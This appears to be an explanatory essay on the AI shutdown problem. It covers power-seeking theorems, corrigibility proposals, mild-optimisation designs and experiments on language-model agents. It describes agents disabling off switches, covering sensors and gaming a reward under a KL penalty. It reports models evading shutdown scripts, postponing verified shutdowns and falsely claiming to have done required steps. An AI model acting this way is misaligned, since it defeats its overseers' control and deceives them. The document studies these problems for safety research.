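An agent that is off can't pursue its objective, so for most objectives, staying on is an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps the agent reach other goals. The agent needs no survival instinct to have this goal. *The Off-Switch Game* repeats a line by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any efficient goal-directed system would have four instrumental goals. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, lists them as becoming more efficient, protecting the main goal from change, gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this pattern instrumental convergence.

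### When the robot disables its switch

The ten-step cleaning robot's utility counts truly clean floors. Suppose its owner will press the off switch after step 5 with probability p. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it expects 4 clean floors before that point and 4(1 − p) after it, or 8 − 4p in total. If it spends one step disabling the switch, it cleans for the other nine and expects 7.2. It therefore disables the switch if p exceeds 0.2.

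Scoring the floor removed this robot's reason to cover its sensor, but not its reason to avoid shutdown. A robot rewarded for "clean" readings has the same threshold for disabling the switch, because it expects 9 − 5p if it only covers the sensor and 8 if it also disables the switch.

Disabling the switch takes one step, so the robot gains by doing so whenever it expects to lose more than one step to shutdown. In a hundred-step run with the same possible press after step 5, the robot would lose 95 steps if the switch were pressed, so a probability of just over 1% that it will be pressed is enough to make disabling it worthwhile.

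### How common the incentive is

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general version of the argument for MDPs. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy, and E averages over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't influence. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The off state then has a power of 1/2, because the agent must accept whatever reward that state has. A room has a power of 2/3 if the agent can either stay in it or leave for one other room, because the agent can pick whichever has the higher reward.

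The main theorems are about how many reward functions make a given choice optimal. Suppose a robot in a doorway can switch itself off, or go into the kitchen or the hall and stay there. The three final states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order, which gives six arrangements. A robot that maximises its long-run average reward goes wherever the 3 is, so shutdown is best in two arrangements and staying on is best in four. With nine rooms instead of two, staying on is best in nine arrangements out of ten. Turner and colleagues prove that the same kind of majority holds whatever set of rewards one starts with. In the video game Pac-Man, one of their examples, most ways of assigning rewards to states make it best not to die at once, though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

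The theorems assume a finite MDP whose state the agent can see, an exactly optimal policy, and a shutdown state that the agent can never leave. For agents that discount the future, the theorems also require the options on one side to include a relabelled copy of the options on the other, which Turner and colleagues say is hard to satisfy. The result about shutdown avoids this requirement by considering only long-run averages, on which a one-time loss such as the robot's lost step has no effect. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

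In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the counting. He imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as much like being off. In the second case, the number of states on each side is little help in predicting what the agent will do. I find no good answer to this within the theorem. It shows that the incentive is common among arbitrary reward functions, but designers don't choose reward functions arbitrarily.

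### From optimal policies to trained ones

A trained policy may be far from optimal, and it may not pursue its reward at all. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) extends the theorem to an agent that has learned some goal consistent with its training. In a new situation, the agent can shut down or move to other states, none of which it saw in training. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward of the off state with that of a state the agent could keep returning to produces a goal that favours staying on. The new goal fits the training equally well, because training involved neither state. If there are n states the agent could keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals consistent with training favour avoiding shutdown, which is 83% for five such states.

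This becomes a probability only if training is equally likely to produce each of those goals, which Krakovna and Kramar list among their simplifying assumptions. A second paper by Thorstad, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), compares the assumption to expecting someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes to be undecided about stealing an albino one. Brown and Young's maze agents are also evidence against it, because they usually carried over preferences for shape rather than colour. Real training favours some goals over others, and the theorem can't establish whether it favours the ones that accept shutdown.

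*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power helps with most goals, but argues that this is more likely to predict behaviour when agents have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats it as an open empirical question whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as a loss. The proofs give designers a reason to check for shutdown resistance, and the robot's calculation shows what to check: how much the agent would lose if shut down, how likely shutdown is, and how little the agent would have to give up to prevent it.

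### Learners that ignore interruptions

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong tried to stop reinforcement learners from learning to avoid interruptions. They call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions don't change the policy it eventually learns. Q-learning has this property, and Sarsa, a similar method, has it after a small change.

Q-learning values the next state by the best action available, while Sarsa values it by the action that actually follows. Suppose the owner interrupts the robot after step 5 by forcing it to stand still. Sarsa includes the standing still in its estimates, so it learns that leaving the switch alone is worth 8 − 4p and disables the switch when p exceeds 0.2. Q-learning records that standing still earns nothing, but it continues to value step 6 as though the robot could clean, so it learns that leaving the switch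 alone is worth 8 for any p.

This works only if the learner treats the interruption as an action it was forced to take. If the designer adds a separate "off" state with no reward, Q-learning will also learn the value 8 − 4p and disable the switch. The robot also needs some uninterrupted runs, or it will never learn the value of cleaning after step 5. Policy-gradient methods, which designers often use to train language-model agents, learn from the rewards the policy received, so interruptions affect what they learn unless designers correct for the lost reward.

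### Planners and what their models leave out

A planner has no reason to disable a switch if its model doesn't include anyone pressing the switch. But leaving this out of the model isn't a safeguard, because the planner may still disable the switch by accident, as in one of the tied two-step plans.

Adding the owner to the model can make matters worse. Suppose the planner's goal is a clean floor after step 10, and p is the chance that the owner presses the switch. If the planner leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.8(1 − p). If it disables the switch first, its chance is 0.8, because only the last step counts and using a step on the switch doesn't reduce its score. It will therefore disable the switch whenever p is above zero. The planner scored on every step, by contrast, left the switch alone when the chance of a press was 20%.

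A hard constraint that the switch must work after every step rules out this plan, but it still allows the agent to lock the owner out of the room, since the switch would still work. The designer would have to foresee every way of preventing a press, or put the shutdown mechanism beyond the agent's reach, as NASA's engineers did on Deep Space 1. Chin likewise recommends shutdown mechanisms that don't depend on the agent agreeing that shutdown is appropriate. This seems to be the most dependable remedy when the agent can't reach the mechanism, but an agent with wide access to its own computers may be able to.

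### Utility functions that accept shutdown

Nate Soares and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked whether a utility function alone could make an agent accept shutdown. They set five conditions for an agent with a shutdown button:

- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It doesn't try to prevent people from pressing the button.
- It doesn't press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
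- It builds successors and helpers only if they obey the button too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The conditions conflict. An agent that values being off less than continuing to run has a reason to stop the button from shutting it down, while an agent that values being off more has a reason to press the button itself.

#### Compensating the agent

Armstrong's utility indifference tries to make being switched off and carrying on worth exactly the same to the agent. When someone presses the button, the agent receives a bonus that makes up for the utility it expected to gain by carrying on. The cleaning robot would receive 4 if it were switched off after step 5. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 4 + 4(1 − p) + 4p = 8 for every p, which is more than 7.2.

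With this bonus, the robot in effect maximises its expected utility assuming nobody presses the switch, so it makes no preparations for shutdown, such as putting a wet mop somewhere safe. If the switch's wire comes loose, fixing it takes the robot a step and gains it nothing. For the same reason, if the robot builds a helper, it won't make any effort to give the helper a working switch.

The robot may even have an incentive to be switched off at certain times. Suppose it will learn after step 5 whether the remaining floor is easy (5 more clean floors) or hopeless (none), with equal probability. A robot that simply cleans expects 4 + 2.5 = 6.5. If it can spend one early step arranging for its owner to press the switch only when the floor is hopeless, then the floor is easy whenever nobody presses the switch, so the bonus is 5. The robot expects 3.2 + 5 = 8.2 and makes the arrangement, although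 it cleans less. A more careful definition of the bonus can block this manipulation, but it doesn't give the robot a reason to repair its switch.

#### Not caring how long the run lasts

Thorstad restates a theorem that Elliott Thornley proved about the same conflict. It covers agents that have transitive preferences, reason backwards from later choices, and care whether a shutdown button is pressed only because of what follows. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

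Thornley's solution is an agent that prefers one course of events to another only when both last equally long. Its preferences therefore violate completeness, one of the axioms behind the utility theorem. Such a robot has no preference between 4 clean floors in five steps and 8 in ten, but it prefers 8 clean floors in ten steps to 7.2. Disabling the switch makes a ten-step run more likely, which doesn't matter to the robot, and makes that run worse, so the robot leaves the switch alone at every p. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* argues that preferences between runs of the same length are enough to keep such an agent useful.

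Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained deep reinforcement learners to behave this way in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to lengthen the game. According to Thorstad, the agents learned to choose long and short games almost equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each.

Thorstad thinks this approach sacrifices too much. In one example, a game lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three more and lets the agent collect both coins instead of one. The trained agent would press the button only half the time, even if the longer game offered a thousand coins. This would be a real drawback in a robot that should recharge its battery and keep working. But an agent that extended its run whenever it gained from doing so would also disable its off switch. Designers would need some way to allow extensions like recharging without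 allowing the agent to disable the switch.

Thorstad also objects that the theorem leaves out the information a request gives the agent. The dog in Thorstad's example would rather eat something disgusting it has found, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and an agent that respects people's wishes would count ignoring the request as bad in itself. This is plausible for an agent that already has such values, but people want an off switch partly in case the agent lacks them.

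### Agents that are unsure what people want

In the off-switch game, the robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it doesn't know exactly what they are. The robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, deferring is worth 6, because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. If the human errs with probability e, deferring is worth

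0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e = 6 − 10e.

The robot therefore defers as long as e is below 0.4. More generally, when the possible gain and loss are equal and the action looks good on balance, the robot defers if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. For example, a robot that is 90% sure the action is good defers only to people who err less than 10% of the time.

*The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car can determine what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is confident and wrong about what people want will treat its owner the same way. As the robot learns more about people, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer to them.

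If the robot assumes the human presses the off switch at random, it gains nothing by waiting for the human rather than choosing the better of acting immediately and switching itself off.

### Active inference and self-maintenance

The free energy principle describes systems that maintain themselves, which suggests that active inference agents would resist shutdown. Wen, however, expects them to accept correction. What an engineered agent will do depends on the preferences someone gives it, so neither view is enough to predict its behavior.

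Suppose the robot's preferences assign probability 0.9 to a clean floor, and it compares fixed plans and has no preference about its own survival. As before, a step that leaves the floor dirty scores 2.30 and a step of cleaning scores 0.044. If its owner will switch it off after step 5 with probability p, the robot forecasts a clean floor at each later step with probability 0.8(1 − p). When the scores are summed over all steps, the robot disables its switch if p exceeds about 37%. As its preference for a clean floor grows stronger, this threshold falls towards 20%, the same as for the expected-utility robot.

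A preference for staying powered or keeping its sensors working would give the robot a further reason to resist shutdown. So would the drive for information, since the robot can't learn while it is off.

The designer could instead give the robot a preferred probability of being switched off, but this can give it a reason to interfere with the switch. Suppose the preferred probability is 30%, while the owner would press the switch only 5% of the time. The robot's forecast then fits its preference better if it gets itself switched off more often. If the two numbers are swapped, it has a reason to prevent some of the presses.

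### Experiments on language-model agents

A language-model agent has no written utility function to put into these calculations, so researchers test its behaviour directly. In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further problems anyway.

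Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered Grok 4's rate to 2%.

#### Conflicting instructions

The models were told to finish the problems but also that they would be shut down. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested whether this conflict explained the resistance. It rebuilt the task for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted the model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem. When told in advance that it must allow shutdown, the model complied in 84% of 1,000 episodes. In the rest, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress.

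The researchers then told the model that shutdown mattered more than the problems, and that it should comply by asking for the next problem. Compliance rose to 100% and stayed there when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced. The same instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini. All three models also always complied when the shutdown request came after they had finished the problems.

A critic replied in the comments that working around a shutdown to finish a task is what the theory of instrumental goals predicts. Clear instructions can override this reasoning in one case, but nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers answered that stopping a shutdown to complete a particular task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment gave no evidence of such a tendency. Both points hold. The experiment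 is poor evidence that models value survival for its own sake, but an agent can resist shutdown without valuing survival, as the cleaning robot does when it disables its switch.

#### Who the agent is protecting

*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios. In each, a simulated person gives an agent with tools a decision about the agent itself, such as whether to shut down, hand its work to a replacement or report its own fault. An AI judge rates the agent's behaviour, and a rule-based check of the agent's tool-use record determines whether the step the person needed happened.

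The agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of those cases, the agent never took the needed step. Often this wasn't apparent from the conversation, because in 35% of the cases the agent promised to take the step and didn't, and in another 9% it falsely claimed to have taken it. Self-preservation was most common in decisions about giving up access or computing power, at 69%, while the rate for shutdown was near the middle.

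Twelve of the scenarios had variants that each removed one source of pressure. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the needed step fell from 24% to 12%. Episodes in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while those in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. Giving the agent more detailed instructions, or making sure the work would continue without it, reduced only the episodes in which agents cited the task.

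Stated reasons may be false, so Zhang and colleagues also compared scenarios that differed in who or what would bear the cost.

| Decision | Self-preservation in one version | Self-preservation in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling transcripts to train a deception detector | 21% if it will monitor the agent | 7% if it will monitor another agent or a person |
| Taking a knowledge test | 24% if a high score leads to the agent's deletion | 5% if the score changes nothing |
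| Deleting the agent's own memory | 54% if it holds a clinic's only copy of some notes | 10% if it doesn't |
| Choosing which services survive a cost cut | 64% if an ordinary tool would go | 51% if the agent would go |

The first two rows are hard to explain by conflicting instructions, since the agents behaved worse when the result affected them. The last two rows fit that explanation better, because agents resisted more when patients' notes were at risk. They also protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves, though that difference could be due to chance.

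Some of the 26.4% may have causes other than self-preservation. Claude Haiku 5.5 often handed the decision back to the person. The researchers counted this as delay, although it can be reasonable. Weaker models sometimes ended the conversation too early. The simulated person also stayed silent after handing over the decision, whereas a real person might have repeated the request. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B recognised nearly every episode as a test but still showed self-preservation.

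#### Direct orders, genuine and fake

Agents comply far more often with a plain order to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and asked seven models to continue from there. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of software tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7% on the second set of tasks.

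The signature matters because an agent that obeys every request to stop is easy to sabotage. Without the signature, Qwen's rate on the second set rose to 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored genuine requests, stopped for 26 of 32 fakes, whereas Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. Some of what looks like resistance is therefore reasonable suspicion of a request that anyone could have written.

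In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the agent had checked the signature and found it genuine, so suspicion about the request doesn't explain all of them. In one test, Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was real, then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it.

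## Designs that limit how hard an agent pursues its objective

An off switch helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. Designers can make problems less likely by limiting how hard an agent pursues its objective, though this somewhat reduces its performance. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove a version of the claim that nobody can write an objective that is safe to maximise. The full claim, if true, would be a strong reason for such limits.

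### How much information a safe objective needs

A consequentialist objective scores outcomes regardless of the actions that produced them. A designer can therefore reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but the agent is also free to use any method that works.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy define catastrophe by comparing a useless policy with a highly capable agent that maximises an arbitrary objective. The useless policy is chosen with no knowledge of the world or of the designer's wishes, and it is fairly harmless. A humanoid robot run by an untrained network, for example, falls over and stays there. The capable agent is much worse, because it rearranges the world to suit its objective. On a scale from −1 to 1, they expect the capable agent to score close to 0 and the useless policy to score well above that. They define a catastrophe as an average result below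 some threshold V† between these two scores. The threshold can lie anywhere in that range, so "catastrophe" may cover a ruined world or a result slightly worse than doing nothing.

The main theorem concerns an agent that maximises a stand-in r̂ for the designer's true preferences r\*. If the average result is to stay at or above V†, then

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D[V† ‖ b].

- I(r\*; r̂) is the information, in bits, that the stand-in carries about the true preferences.
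- p is the attainability. For each outcome, take the chance that a capable agent aiming for it could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. p is the highest such chance.
- b is the baseline, the average result of maximising an arbitrary objective plus half its standard deviation.
- D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here between two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and b.

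To see why attainability matters, suppose the designer gives the agent a list of good outcomes and the agent takes the first one it can reach. If each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being reachable, the list needs about a billion entries.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the divergence is

0.5 log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.3 bits.

An attainability of one in a billion raises this to 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is a lot of information about someone's preferences, but it would easily fit on a cheap memory stick.

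Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy nevertheless conclude that the amount is prohibitive. In their example of a coding agent, an outcome is a long record of prompts, data and logs. They estimate that specifying one might take terabytes, and that a full contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. Their formula gives such figures only if the baseline is extraordinarily small. Halving the baseline adds half a bit, so a baseline of one in a million still requires only about 1.1 gigabytes in total. For the divergence alone to reach one terabyte, the baseline would have to be about 2 to the power of −16 trillion, a decimal point followed by nearly five trillion zeros.

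A baseline that small is conceivable, since almost every random terabyte of data is noise. But the designer only has to identify an acceptable outcome, which can take far less information than describing it in full. If one outcome in a million were acceptable, 20 bits would be enough to identify one. The paper's conclusion therefore depends on how rare good outcomes are, and the paper illustrates that rarity but doesn't measure it.

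The bound is trivial in a small environment. If the ten-step cleaning robot cleans at every step, it has an 11% chance of ten clean floors, so 1/p is at most about nine. With the same threshold and baseline, the bound is at most 22 bits.

#### What the theorem assumes

The proof relies on four main assumptions, along with technical ones such as that maximising an arbitrary objective doesn't give a negative result on average:

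- The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. The paper suggests updating the objective as the agent acts, which would avoid this assumption.
- The agent knows its environment and finds the policy that is exactly best for the stand-in objective. A trained network may do neither.
- The designer's preferences carry no information about what is attainable.
- The values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution.

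Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. It implies that an agent that knows one broken vase is bad can infer nothing about a broken vase on another shelf. A second theorem partly relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups. Outcomes within a group have the same value, while the values of different groups are independent. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the chance of reaching the most attainable group.

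Grouping outcomes could greatly shrink the bound. Suppose one group is "the power grid keeps running as it does now", and a capable agent could nearly always achieve it. Then p is close to 1, and the designer's list needs only one entry. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy expect grouping to help little, but they argue this for a special case in which either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is. That assumption seems too strong, because an agent may be able to keep a grid running without being able to produce one particular log of its operation.

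Defining the group is still difficult. In the paper's example, the designer rewards a coding agent for avoiding power cuts and passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them and then alters the simulator to pass the tests. The grid keeps running, but at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

### Why a little optimisation can help

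The same paper proves that a poor objective can still be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. The agent starts from a distribution P₀ over policies and chooses a new distribution P to maximise

λ × (expected stand-in reward) − D[P ‖ P₀].

The number λ sets how strongly the agent optimises. The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by e^(λ × its expected reward) and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

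Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy start from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing. They prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, some objective and some positive λ do better than those policies, provided those policies aren't all equally good. Their proof uses an objective made of a weak copy of the true preferences plus random noise. Optimising it slightly produces a gain from the copy, while the noise averages out. The theorem doesn't determine the size of the gain or provide a way to find the right λ.

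The formula also works from other starting points. Suppose the robot's reward counts "clean" readings, and it starts by imitating human cleaners. In 60% of runs it cleans throughout, in 39% it idles, and in 1% it covers its sensor and then idles.

| λ | Cleans throughout | Covers the sensor | Average "clean" readings | Average clean floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1% | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 97% | 3% | 8.0 | 7.7 |
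| 3 | 75% | 25% | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 29% | 71% | 8.7 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 9.0 | 0.02 |

At first, optimisation mainly removes the robot's idling. After that, it mainly shifts the robot from cleaning to covering its sensor. The reward rises with each row of the table, so it can't be used to tell when to stop optimising.

### Penalties for leaving a trusted policy

The divergence in that formula is a KL penalty, which developers commonly use when they fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning. The base policy, where training starts, is usually the pretrained model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that maximising reward without this penalty collapses the model onto its highest-scoring outputs. Adding the penalty makes training approximate a Bayesian update, with the base policy as the prior and the reward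 as evidence.

The penalty for always doing something that the base policy does with probability x is ln(1/x). The base policy covers the sensor in 1% of runs, so a robot that covers it in every run incurs a penalty of ln 100, or about 4.6. An agent with a total penalty limit of 10 can make a behaviour certain if the base policy shows it about once in 22,000 runs. The penalty for an action that the base policy never takes is infinite, so the agent can't take it.

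Cohen and colleagues explain that this protection weakens when the base policy only predicts what trusted people would do, because a careful predictor doesn't rule out actions in situations it has never seen. Suppose people would never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, but the predictor assigns this a 1% chance in an unfamiliar kitchen. An agent that does it every time receives a penalty of 4.6, but the penalty would be infinite if it were measured against the people themselves.

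An agent can provably exploit this on a large scale. Once something unprecedented has happened, some policy achieves nearly the maximum reward at little total penalty. The limit on the penalty depends on the length of a program that describes the objective, the event and the target score, not on how safely the people behaved. More training data helps only by making the simplest remaining new event more complex, and that complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that considers all programs, as AIXI does.

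Cohen and colleagues tested for the same weakness in a real model, Mixtral, an older open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. With a budget of 20 per conversation, the agent used much of it early on to switch to silence. The student then fell silent too, and the scoring program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, rated the original model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons, and still did so in 85% when the budget was 10.

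The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than the penalty indicated. The silence was no less frequent in longer conversations, because continuing it added almost nothing to the penalty. They therefore recommend limiting the total penalty for a conversation rather than the average per word. The harm was mild, and the experiment didn't test whether reward-maximising policies are simple in general.

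They propose considering several plausible models of the trusted people and giving each action the lowest probability that any model assigns it. Suppose one model predicts sweeping 90% of the time and dusting 10%, while another predicts sweeping 80%, dusting 18% and wet mopping 2%. The minimums are 80%, 10% and 0%. The base policy asks a person for help with the remaining 10%, and the agent can't mop. If the true model is among those considered, an agent that stays within its budget relative to this cautious policy also stays within it relative to the people. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation for a large model.

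### Quantilisation

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different design, the quantiliser. It ranks actions from a base distribution, such as those a person might choose, by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's guarantee that the expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Choosing from the top 10% therefore has at most ten times the expected cost, and choosing from the top 1% at most a hundred times.

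The guarantee holds because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Suppose the robot quantilises over the same mixture of human plans, ranked by expected "clean" readings. With q = 0.5, the top half consists of the 1% of plans that cover the sensor and another 49% that clean, so the robot covers its sensor 2% of the time and averages 7.84 clean floors. With q = 0.1, it covers the sensor 10% of the time and averages 7.2. With q = 0.01, it always covers the sensor and never leaves a clean floor.

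Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee applies. Carey divides true performance into the stated reward and a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part can only lower performance, average performance is at least

(average stated reward) − k/q,

where k is the average hidden loss in the demonstrations. The human plans have a hidden loss of 0.09, because 1% of them produce nine false readings. With q = 0.5 the robot averages 8.02 "clean" readings, and 8.02 − 0.09/0.5 = 7.84, exactly its true performance.

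The guarantee fails if the hidden part can also be hugely positive. The demonstrators' record may look acceptable only because rare, large benefits offset rare disasters, and a quantiliser might discard those benefits and keep the disasters. Carey shows that when hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilisers on three tasks with flawed rewards. In one, the reward for a simulated hopping robot measured how far it leaned forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner made the robot lean until it fell over. Quantilisers outperformed the ordinary learners on all three tasks. They did substantially better than plain imitation only on the hopping task with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only one of the three with a theoretical guarantee.

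MIRI notes that quantilisers also behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilises each step separately, the probability of an unusual action can increase by a factor of up to 1/q at every step. A harmful plan that needs three unusual steps, each with a 1% chance, has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution. With q = 0.1 at each step, that chance can rise to one in a thousand. Quantilising over whole plans avoids this, but requires a base distribution over whole plans.

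A commenter on Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantiliser an open problem. Carey kept the highest-scoring demonstrations and trained a network to imitate them. This leaves few demonstrations to train on, since the top 1% of the 901 for one task is only nine.

### Stopping early

Designers can also stop optimising before further optimisation of a flawed objective makes the results worse. In best-of-n selection, for example, a system generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the robot draws n plans from the human mixture and keeps the one with the most expected "clean" readings, it averages 4.8 clean floors with one plan, 7.5 with five and 2.9 with a hundred.

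*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that under certain conditions the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. If the reward rises and then falls, increasing n further will only lower it. But the reward can also fall before it rises, so stopping at the first fall is sometimes a mistake.

Either way, designers have to measure true performance, and they use a stand-in because that is difficult. People may be able to check a sample of outputs, but the best stopping point in testing may not be the best one after deployment. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy also leave open whether a system that has stopped learning is safe, since it may still behave as if it were pursuing outcomes.

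### Golden Handcuffs

All these methods limit optimisation in general. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, instead propose an agent that optimises freely in familiar situations but avoids new ones. It is a variant of AIXI, the incomputable ideal reward maximiser, and it works as follows:

1. The true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior beliefs allow for a reward as low as −L, where L is a large number.
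2. In familiar situations the agent learns that −L is very unlikely, so it usually takes whatever action has the highest expected reward.
3. If even the best available plan has an expected value of −1 or less, the agent hands the next action to a mentor, which may be a person or a trusted program. Values here are discounted averages, so a constant reward of 0.9 has a value of 0.9.
4. The agent also hands over at random for longer periods, so that it can learn from its mentors. These periods start less and less often as time passes.

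Suppose L is 999, so the worst reward the agent can imagine is −999, and the agent is used to a reward of 0.9. A new scheme would usually give a reward of 1 but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of −999. Its expected value is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 999 = 0, which is less than 0.9, so the agent declines. If the worst reward it could imagine were 0, the scheme would be worth 0.999 and the agent would accept. The agent's existing rewards are the golden handcuffs, because it has little to gain from a change and much to lose. If every available plan had at least a 0.2% chance of leading to −999 forever, the agent would hand control to a mentor.

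#### Avoiding events without a list of them

The agent doesn't need a list of dangers. Suppose nobody has ever covered the cleaning robot's sensor. One of the worlds the agent considers possible matches the real world until somebody covers the sensor, then gives a reward of −L forever. The agent's experience can't rule this world out, because that experience would have been the same in either world.

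The imagined world's weight depends on how many extra bits it takes to describe the event. If these are the only two candidate worlds and the description takes ten extra bits, the imagined world has a probability of 1/1,025. With L = 999, covering the sensor is then worth about 0.02, so an agent that usually gets 0.9 leaves the sensor alone. With L = 2,049, the value falls to −1.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove the general result that the agent never causes an event before a mentor does if L ≥ 2^(K + C), where K is the length of the shortest program that can recognise the event and C is a constant. If the mentors are themselves short programs and L is large enough, the agent also never takes an action that all of them would rule out.

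This improves on an earlier design from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). That agent takes the most probable world models that together make up a share β of its belief, and picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. As β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent won't cause a given unprecedented event before its mentor does.

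Each agent does more than copy its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent comes to choose the better action more than half the time.

#### What the handcuffs cost

Ebtekar and Cohen also limit the agent's regret, meaning how far it falls short of its best mentor. Over T steps, the total squared shortfall grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the average shrinks towards zero. The earlier design had no such rate. However, the bound contains the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3), so with L = 999 it exceeds the largest possible total until the agent has taken more than 10²⁰ steps. The agent may do much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

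A larger L is also better for safety but worse for performance. Each extra bit needed to describe an event doubles the L that the safety result requires. An event that takes 1,000 bits to describe, about as much data as a long sentence, needs an L of at least 10³⁰¹. The guarantee therefore rules out only simple unprecedented events, and many harms people worry about, such as subtle manipulation, may not be simple.

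The agent's reliance on its mentors also declines slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the schedule in the theorem, at the millionth step the agent has a 1% chance per step of starting a mentor period about 230 steps long, so mentors are in control about 70% of the time. That share falls to about 4% by the trillionth step.

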